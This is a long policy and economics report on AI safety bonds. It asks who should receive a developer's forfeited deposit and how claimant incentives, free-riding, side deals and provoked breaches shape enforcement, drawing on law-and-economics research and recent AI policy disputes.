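# Who should receive a forfeited AI safety bond, and would they enforce it?

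## What is a safety bond, and what depends on who receives the money?

A safety bond is money, or some other asset, that a company sets aside and loses if it breaks a stated safety commitment. The companies here are AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models and have published rules for what they will do before they release one. Many of those rules are what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay the model if they are not. The primer gives the example of a model that could coach a novice in building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and could store it only where terrorists would be very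 unlikely to steal it. A developer that had posted a bond would lose it if it broke either condition.

A tenant's deposit works in much the same way, and it shows why the recipient matters. The landlord inspects the flat, alleges the damage and keeps the money, so he is likely to claim for real damage but may also claim for a stain that was there before the tenant moved in. If the money went to the city treasury instead, the tenant would lose the same sum, but the landlord would have little reason to look for damage, and the treasury would never have seen the flat. The choice of recipient therefore changes who bothers to enforce and who has a reason to cheat. It can also change how much the payer minds the loss, if the payer cares where the money goes.

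### Five roles and a $500 million example

Suppose that a developer lodges $500 million and forfeits all of it if it deploys a model without the safeguards that its own policy requires. The contract refers to the policy as it stood on the day of the deposit, because a developer that could rewrite the policy later could rewrite its way out of the bond. The contract is fictional. It has five roles:

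- The developer makes the promise and puts up the money.
- The trustee, a neutral party such as a bank, holds the money and pays it out under the agreed rules.
- The claimant alleges a breach, gathers the proof and demands forfeiture, which is the transfer of the bond away from the developer.
- The adjudicator, perhaps an arbitrator or a panel of experts, decides whether the breach took place.
- The beneficiary, or recipient, gets the $500 million if it did.

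One party can hold several of these roles, as the landlord does, or a different party can hold each one. For example, the Midas Project, a group that tracks how AI companies change and violate their safety policies, could act as claimant while someone else received the money.

Two real disputes illustrate the work involved. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is even closer to the fictional contract. OpenAI rated the model "High" in cybersecurity, which on Gallagher's reading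 should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only to models that also showed long-range autonomy. Two outside critics found no ambiguity, and no independent body existed to settle the matter before the model shipped. The rest of this report assumes that the contract has a workable trigger and a competent adjudicator, so that such disputes end in a ruling.

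### What a broken promise costs today

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the policy as having a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

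Anthropic forfeited no money when it changed the policy, because it had staked none. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that outsiders could easily get the impression that the commitments were irrevocable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the fine print is a weak defence, because people relied on the promises and breaking them made later trust and coordination harder. The harm he describes is to Anthropic's reputation, and the company's critics cannot claim payment for it.

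A bond on the 2023 text would have kept the promise expensive to break after the company changed its mind, which is the purpose of a bond and also the main objection to one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. A bond could also distort testing. Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Half a billion dollars would add to that pressure, because a developer can avoid forfeiture either by installing the safeguards or by testing its model in a way that finds no need for them, and only a good adjudicator can tell the difference.

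Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The latest version seems to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), effective 8 July. None of the February to May revisions listed on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) restored the old pledge, though the April revision spelled out that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

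In November Anthropic paused some of its work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the measures in an essay. The company moved the start of pretraining (the first long stage of training) for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its security and safety work is not good enough by then (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause and then, nine months later, paused without one, so there was no promise for a bond to secure. The software blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready.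 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the measures voluntary and unilateral and hopes to formalise them over time.

The other recent case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports its terms. The companies undertook to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and give the results to a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) points out that it has no legal weight. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports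 that it includes no penalties and no duty to publish what the auditors find, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor. Anyone who wanted to enforce the accord would have no sum to claim, little evidence to support a claim and no court to rule on it.

The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). At the end of November, Amodei was still offering an early outline of possible legislation. Its five principles range from requiring risk assessments to letting the authorities block training or deployment. None of the five, as summarized by Mynavi News, involves a deposit.

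An earlier round of promises to the White House, made in 2023, offers some evidence on how companies behave without a penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights (a model's learned numbers, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. I would not read these scores as rates of broken promises.

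Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means they found no public evidence. A claimant under a bond would face the same lack of public evidence and would have to supply proof.

Large AI developers can already be fined for breaking some safety promises. A California law, SB 53, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares that figure with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion. The fictional bond is 500 times the maximum fine but still less than 0.1% of that valuation. Gallagher also describes how Anthropic responded to the law with a separate, less detailed document, which left its more detailed policy voluntary.

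### The nearest proposal: an escrow for a government

No AI developer appears to have posted a safety bond, though a private arrangement could exist without being publicly known. The closest proposal is in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option, which they call speculative, is an escrow in which the US would hand money, assets or computing power to a third party and get them back only if it kept its word.

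They show why the money has to be recoverable. A government that plans to break its promise will still accept a loss that it bears either way, because the loss earns trust and leaves breaking the promise as tempting as before. An escrow gives the government a reason to keep its promise, since it gets the money back only if it does. Similarly, a developer that gave $500 million to safety research on the day of its promise might earn goodwill, but the gift would not deter an unsafe deployment a year later.

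Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

- When should the depositor get its assets back? If the date is fixed in advance, the US could wait, collect and then attack. They suggest lodging something the US can leave there indefinitely and still use, such as AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that American users reach remotely.
- How much should it lodge? Too large a sum is politically impossible and too small a sum deters nobody. Worse, a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that has since acquired powerful AI.
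- What if the depositor takes the assets back by force? The holder could destroy them as soon as it notices a breach, which would oblige the US to strike two targets at once.

The first two largely apply to a company too. A bond that expires before the dangerous model is ready protects nobody, and if a developer's revenue keeps multiplying, $500 million can become too small to deter it. A company cannot send an army to a bank, but it can sue or settle with whoever controls the claim.

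Patell and Guest leave open who would benefit from a forfeiture. They write that the jurisdiction housing the chips might seize or destroy them. The US loses the same amount either way, but the jurisdiction's incentives differ. It profits from declaring a breach if it may keep the chips, but if it must destroy them, it gains nothing and enters a dispute with a superpower.

### Three tests for a recipient

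How much a forfeiture hurts the developer depends on who receives the money. Suppose the $500 million would go to a safety research fund, and the developer values each dollar the fund receives at 40 cents because it would have paid for some of that research anyway. The forfeiture then hurts as much as losing $300 million outright. If the developer dislikes the recipient, the forfeiture hurts more than losing $500 million outright. Contracts that name an anti-charity, an organisation the promiser opposes, rely on this effect.

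The choice of recipient also affects deterrence through the recipient's incentive to claim. If *p* is the chance that a breach ends in forfeiture and *L* is the loss as the developer feels it, the expected cost of a breach is *p* × *L*, and the bond deters only when that exceeds what the developer expects to gain by deploying. Suppose *L* is $300 million for the research fund, which collects after nine in ten breaches, and $600 million for a disliked recipient, which collects after three in ten. The expected cost is $270 million with the research fund and $180 million with the disliked recipient. These numbers are made up, but they show that a recipient the developer minds less can deter more if it is more likely to collect. The chance of forfeiture depends partly on the expense of proving a breach and partly on the relationship cost, meaning whatever the claimant loses by antagonising the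 developer, such as funding, access to models, tax revenue or investment. A contract can also have someone other than the recipient make the claim and pay them a share of the money, as a bounty does.

The last test is the scope for abuse, which matters because a reward for enforcing the bond is also a reward for misusing it. One form of abuse is a side deal, in which the claimant drops or weakens a claim in return for something from the developer. Another is a provoked breach, in which the beneficiary causes, invites or invents a breach to collect the money. Destroying the $500 million would remove the reward for provoking a breach, but a claimant with the power to trigger the loss could still make a side deal by charging the developer for silence.

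## When is it worth a beneficiary's while to press a claim?

A beneficiary that learns of a breach can simply let it pass. A claim costs money and may cost the beneficiary a useful friend, so it pays to claim only if

*p* × *s* × *B* + *G* > *c* + *R*

where

- *B* is the bond, $500 million in the fictional contract;
- *p* is the chance that a claim succeeds once somebody makes it (the chance that a breach ends in forfeiture is lower, because sometimes nobody claims);
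- *s* is the claimant's share, the fraction of the forfeited money that the claimant gets;
- *G* is whatever else the claimant gains, such as votes, donors' approval or trouble for a competitor;
- *c* is the cost of claiming, mostly lawyers, experts and staff time;
- *R* is the relationship cost of antagonising the developer.

Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of success and costs $20 million. A claimant with the full share expects an award of $300 million and a net gain of $280 million. It stays silent only if *R* exceeds *G* by more than $280 million. Few charities could lose that much by annoying a developer, but an investor with billions of dollars in the developer could.

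Suppose the claimant is an official whose agency must pass the whole $500 million to the treasury. With *s* at zero, the first term disappears, and the official acts only if *G* exceeds $20 million plus *R*. That condition doesn't depend on the size of the bond or the strength of the evidence. Raising the bond to $5 billion would worry the developer more, but it would give the official no new reason to claim unless a bigger case would also do more for the official's career. Some agencies do have money at stake, and Lemos and Minzner (2014) examine such incentives in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*.

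A small share is enough to cover legal costs. If *G* and *R* are both zero, the claimant breaks even at a share of about 7%. Covering relationship costs takes a much larger share: an *R* of $100 million raises the break-even share to 40%.

The share also affects how much a claimant will spend on its case, because spending more can raise *p*. One more percentage point of *p* is worth $5 million to a claimant with the full share but only $500,000 to one with a tenth. In either case, the developer would pay up to $5 million to prevent that increase, so it will probably outspend a claimant with a small share.

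### Evidence, standing and money

The condition assumes that the claimant can make a claim at all, and for that it first needs evidence. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) contrast the victim of a broken contract, who normally knows who broke it, with the victim of a burglary, who does not know who the burglar is. They think private enforcement works best in the first kind of case, because the victim does not have to find out who is responsible.

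A safety bond is a contract with a known developer, so the main difficulty is finding out whether the developer broke its promise. A research fund can see that a model is on sale, but it cannot see how well the developer guards the weights or what the internal tests found. If secrecy cuts *p* to 3%, even a full-share claimant expects only $15 million from a claim that costs $20 million to press. A right to inspect the developer's records could therefore do more for enforcement than a larger bond.

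The claimant also needs legal standing, the right to bring the claim. Landes and Posner explain that contract law gives this right to the party that received the promise and denies it to strangers, because a contract divides risks between the people who made it. A charity that the contract mentions only as a destination for the money might have trouble showing that it isn't a stranger, so it is safest for the contract to state who may bring the claim.

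The contract could instead let anyone claim, but Landes and Posner see two problems with awarding claims to whoever files first. One enforcer can spend months on an investigation and then lose the claim to another who hears about it and files sooner. People could also file accusations without evidence against large companies and wait for a skilled investigator to buy their claims.

The beneficiary must also be able to pay for the case. A charity with an annual budget of $10 million cannot spend $20 million on a claim, however good the odds, and it might have to close if it lost, which is a 40% chance. An outside funder could solve this by paying the $20 million in return for 30% of any award. The funder would expect to receive $90 million, and the charity $210 million without risking its own money. The deal would have to be legal where the contract applies. Landes and Posner, describing American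 law in 1974, noted that accident victims could not sell their claims to lawyers and that lawyers could not use the corporate form to raise capital. They thought these restrictions might lead to too few claims.

Public agencies also run short of money for enforcement. Landes and Posner report that the US Internal Revenue Service repeatedly argued to its appropriations subcommittee, without success, that more enforcement would bring in far more tax than it cost.

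### Free-riding among several beneficiaries

A contract might split the bond among several charities, perhaps to avoid favouring one of them. Each charity would then prefer that another brought the claim. With ten equal beneficiaries, a successful claim gives each $50 million, so each can expect $30 million on average from a claim, whoever brings it. The charity that brings it must also pay the $20 million cost, leaving an expected $10 million, while the other nine keep the full $30 million each and stay on good terms with the developer.

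Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each charity decides without knowing what the others will do, and any charity that files pays its own $20 million. If we ignore *G* and *R*, then in the equilibrium where all the charities behave alike, each files with the probability that makes the others indifferent between filing and waiting. If *b* is each charity's expected share and *n* is the number of charities, the chance that nobody files is (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

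| Equal beneficiaries | Expected share of each | Chance that nobody claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $150 million | 2% |
| 5 | $60 million | 25% |
| 10 | $30 million | 64% |
| 20 | $15 million | 100% |

With twenty charities, none can recover its costs by filing alone, although together they would gain $280 million. Real charities can coordinate and share the costs, so the table probably overstates the problem when there are few beneficiaries and they are on good terms. It understates the problem when the developer can punish whoever files. With ten beneficiaries, a relationship cost of just over $10 million is enough to stop any of them from filing alone.

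Landes and Posner describe the same problem among customers of a price-fixing cartel, each of whom has lost too little to sue. American law addresses it with the class action, which in effect hands the customers' claims to one lawyer. Bond contracts could copy this by appointing one beneficiary to claim for all and repaying its costs before the beneficiaries divide the money.

### The person who decides

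An organisation may stand to gain $280 million while the person who decides whether to claim gains nothing. A charity's director, for example, earns the same salary after a successful claim. If the claim fails, her board may blame her for wasting $20 million. Bringing a claim may also hurt her own prospects if she hopes to work for an AI developer one day. Conversely, a director who enjoys publicity may bring a claim that is bad for the charity.

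Class actions have this problem too. According to Landes and Posner, the court usually sets the lawyer's fee at a small fraction of the damages, so the lawyer and the defendant can both gain by settling for a higher fee and lower damages. The customers have too little at stake to supervise the lawyer. A beneficiary of a safety bond could reduce the risk by deciding before any breach which findings will oblige its director to claim.

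### Rewarding the enforcer with the penalty

Economists have studied the closely related problem of how to pay people who enforce the law. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) makes the classic proposal, which is aimed mainly at bribery. For example, an inspector who catches an offender facing a $10,000 fine earns the same salary whether or not he reports the offence, so any bribe below $10,000 leaves both of them better off.

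Becker and Stigler suggested letting private individuals and firms investigate and prosecute offences, with the successful enforcer keeping the entire fine. Garoupa and Klerman (2010) explain in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that this removes the temptation to take a bribe, because an enforcer who can collect $10,000 by prosecuting has no reason to accept less for keeping quiet. The English authorities had paid bounties for convictions and shared fines with the enforcer for centuries, but they gradually abandoned the practice in the nineteenth century, as Landes and Posner recount.

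This argument also applies to a bond of fixed size. A claimant with the full share expects to win the same $300 million that the developer expects to lose. A claimant with a 10% share expects only $30 million, so the developer could pay it more than that to drop the claim and still save money. But the enforcers in this theory are strangers to the offender and lose nothing by offending him. A research fund with the full share still wouldn't press the claim if it would lose more than $280 million by damaging its relationship with the developer, unless it had something else to gain. Becker and Stigler's remedy therefore suits a bounty hunter better than a charity that depends on the developer's grants.

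The full share also makes weak claims attractive. If a claim costs $20 million to press, a full-share claimant who has no relationship to protect can expect to profit whenever the chance of success is above 4%, whether or not a breach took place. Becker and Stigler's proposal partly guarded against this by requiring an enforcer who lost to repay the defendant's legal expenses. If the developer also spent $20 million, that rule would raise the break-even chance to just under 8%.

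False claims are unfair, and they also weaken the bond's deterrent effect. In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) show that deterrence depends on how much more people expect to pay if they commit an offence than if they don't. If offenders expect a $1,000 fine and innocent people expect to pay $200 because an enforcer might frame them, offending adds only $800 to the expected fine. Likewise, if a developer that kept its promise still faced a claim with a 5% chance of success, it would expect to lose $25 million. Breaking the promise would then add $275 million to its expected loss instead of $300 million. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a higher reward reduces bribery but encourages framing, so the best reward may be high or low depending on which problem is worse.

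### Would private claimants enforce too much?

In 1975, Landes and Posner replied to Becker and Stigler that enforcers who keep the fines will enforce too much. Their argument starts from Becker's earlier result. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deter a risk-neutral offender equally, since the expected fine is $100 either way. The second requires far fewer investigators, so an efficient government sets a high fine and catches few people.

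A private enforcer treats the $10,000 fine as the price it receives for a conviction. When the fine rises, enforcers spend more on catching each offender, so the probability of conviction goes up, although the government wanted it to go down. In the model, new firms enter until the cost of a conviction equals the fine. Society therefore pays for investigators that the high fine was meant to make unnecessary.

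Most of this does not carry over to a safety bond. There is one developer and one fixed sum, and other firms cannot compete for the claim if the contract names a single claimant. Landes and Posner say that this kind of over-enforcement cannot arise in ordinary contract cases, because the chance of identifying the culprit is already close to 100% and further spending cannot raise it. They make an exception for claims that go to whoever files first. If a breach does $9 of harm and costs $1 to prosecute, the fine is $10 and the first enforcer to file keeps $9 after costs, so enforcers may waste up to $9 racing each other. With $500 million at stake, a race could be very wasteful, which is another reason to name one claimant.

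Two of Landes and Posner's smaller points matter more for a bond. The first is that almost every rule, read literally, forbids some harmless conduct. Building inspectors, for example, overlook violations of code provisions that would prevent new construction in cities if enforced. A claimant that keeps the penalty has no reason to be so lenient. If the developer's policy requires a test report before deployment and the report arrives a day late, a full-share claimant could demand the whole $500 million. More precise drafting would help, but Landes and Posner warn that precise rules open loopholes. They also suggest leaving the discretion with a court, which for a bond would mean letting the adjudicator dismiss trivial breaches or order partial forfeiture.

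An enforcer who knows that somebody is about to commit a crime may earn more by waiting until he has done it. Landes and Posner think competition limits this, because another enforcer might get there first, but naming a single claimant removes that competition. Suppose the research fund learns on Monday that the developer plans to deploy an unsafe model on Friday. A warning might prevent the deployment, but it would cost the fund an expected $280 million. The fund may care enough about safety to give the warning anyway, but the contract should not rely on that. The contract could provide a smaller payment for a warning that prevents a breach.

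### Would they enforce too little?

Polinsky (1979), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Landes and Posner. Private enforcers are paid from fines, and successful deterrence leaves few to collect. They will therefore enforce too little when an offence is harmful enough to make near-total deterrence worthwhile.

An example in his 1980 paper is easy to put into dollars. Everyone has $1,000, and the fine for breaking the rule is also $1,000. Each person's gain from breaking it is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $1,000. Catching every violator would cost $250 per member of the population, and catching half would cost $125.

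Competing private enforcers catch 75% of violators. At that rate, a quarter of the population still breaks the rule, and the fines come to $187.50 per person, which equals the cost of enforcement. If the enforcers caught every violator, nobody would break the rule, so they would spend $250 per person and collect no fines.

An ideal public agency would instead base its detection rate on the harm violations do. If each violation did $700 of harm, the agency would aim to catch 45%, so private enforcers aiming for 75% would be doing too much, as Landes and Posner predicted. If each did $1,250 of harm or more, the agency would make detection certain and deter everyone, while the private enforcers would still aim for only 75%.

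A single private enforcer does even less, catching only 37.5% of violators in the same example, because it knows that more effort leaves fewer people to fine. Polinsky shows that a bounty larger than the fine can correct under-enforcement by competing firms, but no bounty would induce the single enforcer in his example to catch more than half of violators. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on monitoring, strengthens his argument that enforcers hold back because strong deterrence reduces their revenue.

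Polinsky concludes that public enforcement is better when the harm is large enough, even if it costs much more. Safety bonds would cover severe harms, so this seems a strong argument for a public claimant, but it assumes an agency that maximises social welfare. In a similar comparison, Landes and Posner admit that actual public enforcement might look worse than the ideal. An official with a fixed budget and no share of the forfeited money could easily do less to enforce a bond than a private claimant would.

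The monopolist's strategy does not fit a single bond very well. A claimant that can collect $500 million only once has no future forfeitures to protect, although it would if the developer had to replace the money after each one. The underlying problem of paying for vigilance out of penalties still applies.

If the chance of a breach is 2% a year and a claim would net $280 million, a claimant certain to discover any breach would expect to gain $5.6 million a year and would spend no more than that on watching the developer. If the bond worked so well that the chance fell to 0.2%, that limit would fall to $560,000, and the developer might then notice that hardly anyone was watching.

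A larger share cannot fix this once the claimant gets the full $500 million. Somebody else would have to add money, and Garoupa and Klerman point out that when the reward exceeds the penalty, an enforcer can profit by paying people to offend. An annual monitoring fee, payable whether or not the claimant finds a breach, avoids this problem. The developer could fund it when it posts the bond, as long as the trustee makes the payments and the developer cannot stop them.

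## How could a developer and a beneficiary defeat the bond between them?

A beneficiary with good evidence of a breach can spend $20 million on a claim and perhaps win $500 million, or it can offer to sell the developer its silence. If they agree on a price, the trustee returns the bond, nobody rules on the breach, and the unsafe model may stay on sale. A beneficiary can also cheat by helping to cause the breach that it then reports.

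### The price of silence

Suppose that the claimant already has its evidence. If we leave *G* and *R* out of the claim condition, a claim is worth *p* × *s* × *B* − *c* to the claimant, and it will accept any larger sum to stay quiet. The developer will pay up to

*p* × *k* × *B* + *d*

where *d* is its own legal cost, also $20 million, and *k* is the loss it feels from each forfeited dollar. If the developer doesn't care who gets the money, *k* is 1. If it hates the recipient, *k* might be 1.5, and if it values half of what the recipient does with the money, *k* is 0.5. The chance of success is 60%, as before.

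| Claimant's share (*s*) | Felt loss per forfeited dollar (*k*) | Least the claimant accepts | Most the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $280 million | $320 million |
| 20% | $1.00 | $40 million | $320 million |
| 100% | $1.50 | $280 million | $470 million |
| 100% | $0.50 | $280 million | $170 million |

If the beneficiary gets a full share and the developer is indifferent, the two will probably settle. This does little harm to deterrence because the developer still pays between $280 million and $320 million, about what it would expect to lose by fighting. They bargain only over the $40 million in legal costs that they save by settling. But without a ruling, the public doesn't learn that the model is unsafe.

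A claimant with a 20% share is much cheaper to buy off because it gives up only a fifth of the award. The developer saves money at the expense of whoever would have received the other four fifths, much as some drug makers have paid rivals to drop patent challenges at patients' expense. If the two sides split the difference, the developer pays $180 million for a breach that would have cost it $320 million to defend. If the developer bargains hard, it pays just over $40 million.

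The gap between the two prices is *p* × *B* × (*k* − *s*) + *c* + *d*, so the room for a deal grows as the claimant's share falls further below the developer's felt loss. It also grows when the developer hates the recipient. A developer facing forfeiture to a hated recipient feels an expected loss of $450 million but may be able to avoid it by paying $280 million, and such a side deal removes the extra deterrence.

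When the recipient does work that the developer values, no price suits both of them, so the claim goes ahead. But the developer then feels the expected forfeiture of $300 million as a loss of only $150 million, which halves the deterrent. With a full-share claimant, *k* must be below about 0.87 to rule out a deal.

These last two results assume that each dollar paid for silence costs the developer a dollar. If the developer paid the same research fund to do the same work, it would value half of that money too. It could then afford to pay $340 million, which would make a deal possible. Likewise, if the payment went to the same hated organisation, the developer would pay no more than about $313 million. It would do better with a payment it minds less, such as a donation to a third cause that the claimant also likes.

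A beneficiary will accept a smaller payment not to claim if claiming would damage its relationship with the developer. For example, a research fund that would lose $100 million in grants by claiming will accept $180 million. The payment need not look like a bribe, because the developer could renew a grant each year for as long as the fund makes no claim, without either of them mentioning the breach. Paying yearly also protects the developer from a fund that takes the money and claims anyway.

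The developer and the claimant can also make a side deal after the adjudicator has ruled. By then the outcome is certain and the legal fees have been paid. A claimant entitled to the full $500 million would not waive the award for less, and the developer would not pay more, so they have nothing to bargain over. But a claimant entitled to only 20% would waive it for anything above $100 million if the contract allowed it. The contract should therefore require the trustee to pay out after a ruling even if the claimant asks it not to.

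A backup claimant could help prevent a payoff before a ruling. Suppose the right to claim passes to a second organisation if the first does not use it within 90 days, and each would receive the full share. The developer would have to pay each at least $280 million, or $560 million in all, while fighting one claim would cost it $320 million, so it would have no reason to pay either of them. With 20% shares, though, each organisation would accept $40 million, and there would have to be eight of them before paying them all cost as much as fighting a claim. The backup would also have to discover the breach, which the first claimant has agreed to hide.

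### Provoked breaches

Now suppose that no breach has happened, but the beneficiary can spend $10 million to raise the chance of one by five percentage points. Since 60% of claims succeed, the chance of forfeiture rises by three points, which is worth $15 million to a beneficiary with the full share. After subtracting the $10 million and another $1 million in expected legal costs, its expected gain is $4 million. With a share below about 73%, it would expect to lose money. A larger share therefore protects the bond against side deals but makes provoking a breach more attractive.

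The beneficiary might bribe one of the developer's engineers to skip a safety test. A few million dollars might be enough, because the engineer risks a job while the employer risks $500 million. A beneficiary that is also a large customer could press for an early release. One that advises the developer on safety could say that an ambiguous rule allows a deployment, wait for the launch, and then claim that the rule forbade it.

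*Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by the economist Bengt Holmström, analyzes this problem in a group whose total output is visible but whose members' individual efforts are not. Suppose two engineers, Ann and Ben, can each do work that costs them $60 in effort and adds $100 to their joint output. If they split the output equally, each gets back only $50 for $60 of effort, so neither works. Holmström proved that no rule that always divides the whole output among the members can get all of them to make the efficient effort. A harsher rule can, if it gives Ann and Ben $100 each when the output reaches $200 and nothing when it falls short. Slacking then saves $60 of effort but loses $100, so both work.

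If Ben slacks and the output falls short at $100, he and Ann would both rather share it than throw it away. Rasmusen doubts, in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005), that a team would discard an output of 99 because it had aimed for 100. His earlier article, *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987), explains the usual remedy, which is to promise the money to an outsider. The outsider wants to be paid and will refuse to tear up the contract. In this theory, the recipient is there to make the penalty believable.

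Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that the outsider also has a moral hazard, because it profits when the team fails. Ann earns $100 for $60 of effort, a net gain of $40. The outsider can offer her $70 to slack, collect the $100 that Ben produced and keep $30, while Ben gets nothing for his work. Eswaran and Kotwal use this to explain why firms don't use such penalties more often and instead pay for supervision, which costs more.

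A safety bond has the same weakness wherever one employee can cause a breach alone. The contract could excuse any breach that management neither knew about nor should have known about, which would make bribing an engineer useless. But this exception would also give the developer a new defence, and a claimant would have to prove what the managers knew.

Rasmusen suggests a contract under which no outsider profits from failure. In this "massacre" contract, a shortfall leads to a lottery in which one member of the team takes everything and all the others pay. The threat works if the members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. A bond with one developer has no team to punish, but it could still use a lottery. The trustee might wait until somebody alleges a breach and then draw the beneficiary from a list of 100 organisations. Before the draw, raising the chance of forfeiture by three percentage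 points would be worth only $150,000 to each organisation, so none would spend $10 million on provoking a breach. The winner would have a strong incentive to press the claim or sell it to the developer. But until the draw, nobody on the list would have much reason to look for breaches.

### Can a contract rule out side deals?

Economists had tended to dismiss third parties as a solution because they thought a third party would have to be incorruptible. In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström argue that a well-designed contract can use a corruptible third party and still lead to an equilibrium in which nobody makes a side deal.

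Their design for teams rewards the outsider for betraying its accomplice. After a shortfall, the outsider takes the output and may privately name one member of the team. The named member pays a fine, half to the outsider and half to the other member. Suppose the fine is $200 and the outsider has paid Ann $70 to slack. The outsider collects the $100 of output, then names Ann and collects another $100. Ann has received $70 and paid $200, so she loses $130. She can foresee this, so she turns down the $70 and does her job.

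Ann might ask the outsider to sign a second contract that penalizes the outsider for naming her. Baliga and Sjöström reply that nobody could enforce it. The original proceedings are private, so the judge of the second contract would have to ask Ann and the outsider what happened, and the outsider can deny having named her. The fine has already been paid, so it no longer affects either one's incentive to give a particular answer, and the judge has no reliable way to learn the truth.

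This argument depends on secrecy. If the judge of the side contract could see who said what in the original proceedings, or who paid whom, the judge could enforce the side contract. Baliga and Sjöström argue that side deals are a problem only because people can make them in secret, so the original contract should be allowed to operate in secret too. They also assume that the contract can impose very large fines, but admit that limits on what people can pay would make the design harder. In a related design for a buyer and a seller, they assume that both know all the facts. They call such assumptions "strong (but common)".

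Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, relaxes the secrecy assumption. If a side contract can depend on the same statements as the original contract, the team can achieve exactly what it could have achieved without an outsider. The outsider also adds nothing in a middle case, where the statements stay secret but the ruling is public, as court decisions typically are. Ann and the outsider can agree on a penalty that applies if the ruling shows that the outsider named her. The outsider then names Ben instead, and Ann collects half of his fine without working.

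Bull also thinks the betrayal is unreliable. The outsider receives the same amount whichever member it names, so it has no reason to name its accomplice over anyone else, and people who collude often stay loyal to each other.

Bull's assumptions seem to fit a safety bond better. A $500 million payment would show up in the developer's and the recipient's accounts, and a secret forfeiture would not warn anybody about the model. The side contract doesn't need to mention the claim. It could say that the developer will pay the claimant $150 million if the trustee has returned the bond by 31 December, which any arbitrator could check.

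The bond also differs from the team in who gets cheated. In the team, a deal between Ann and the outsider hurts Ben, who signed the original contract and whose interests the design protects. A simple bond may have only two parties with money at stake, the developer and the beneficiary. When they make a side deal, neither objects, and the people the safety promise was supposed to protect did not sign the contract. The contract therefore needs a third party who must approve any settlement and gains nothing from it. The trustee could have a duty to send every alleged breach to the adjudicator, whatever the claimant later says.

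The contract could also pay for evidence of a side deal. Baliga and Sjöström attribute this idea to Maskin and Tirole, but assume that no such evidence exists because the problem would otherwise be too easy. Suppose that offering money for silence is itself a breach that forfeits the whole bond. A written offer of $300 million would then give a full-share claimant proof worth $500 million. The developer would pay at most $320 million for silence, so it could not make an offer worth accepting. But a claimant with a 20% share would receive only $100 million for reporting the offer, so it would still accept $150 million to keep quiet. The clause also would not cover a grant that the developer renews without saying why, and a claimant might try to coax the developer into making an offer.

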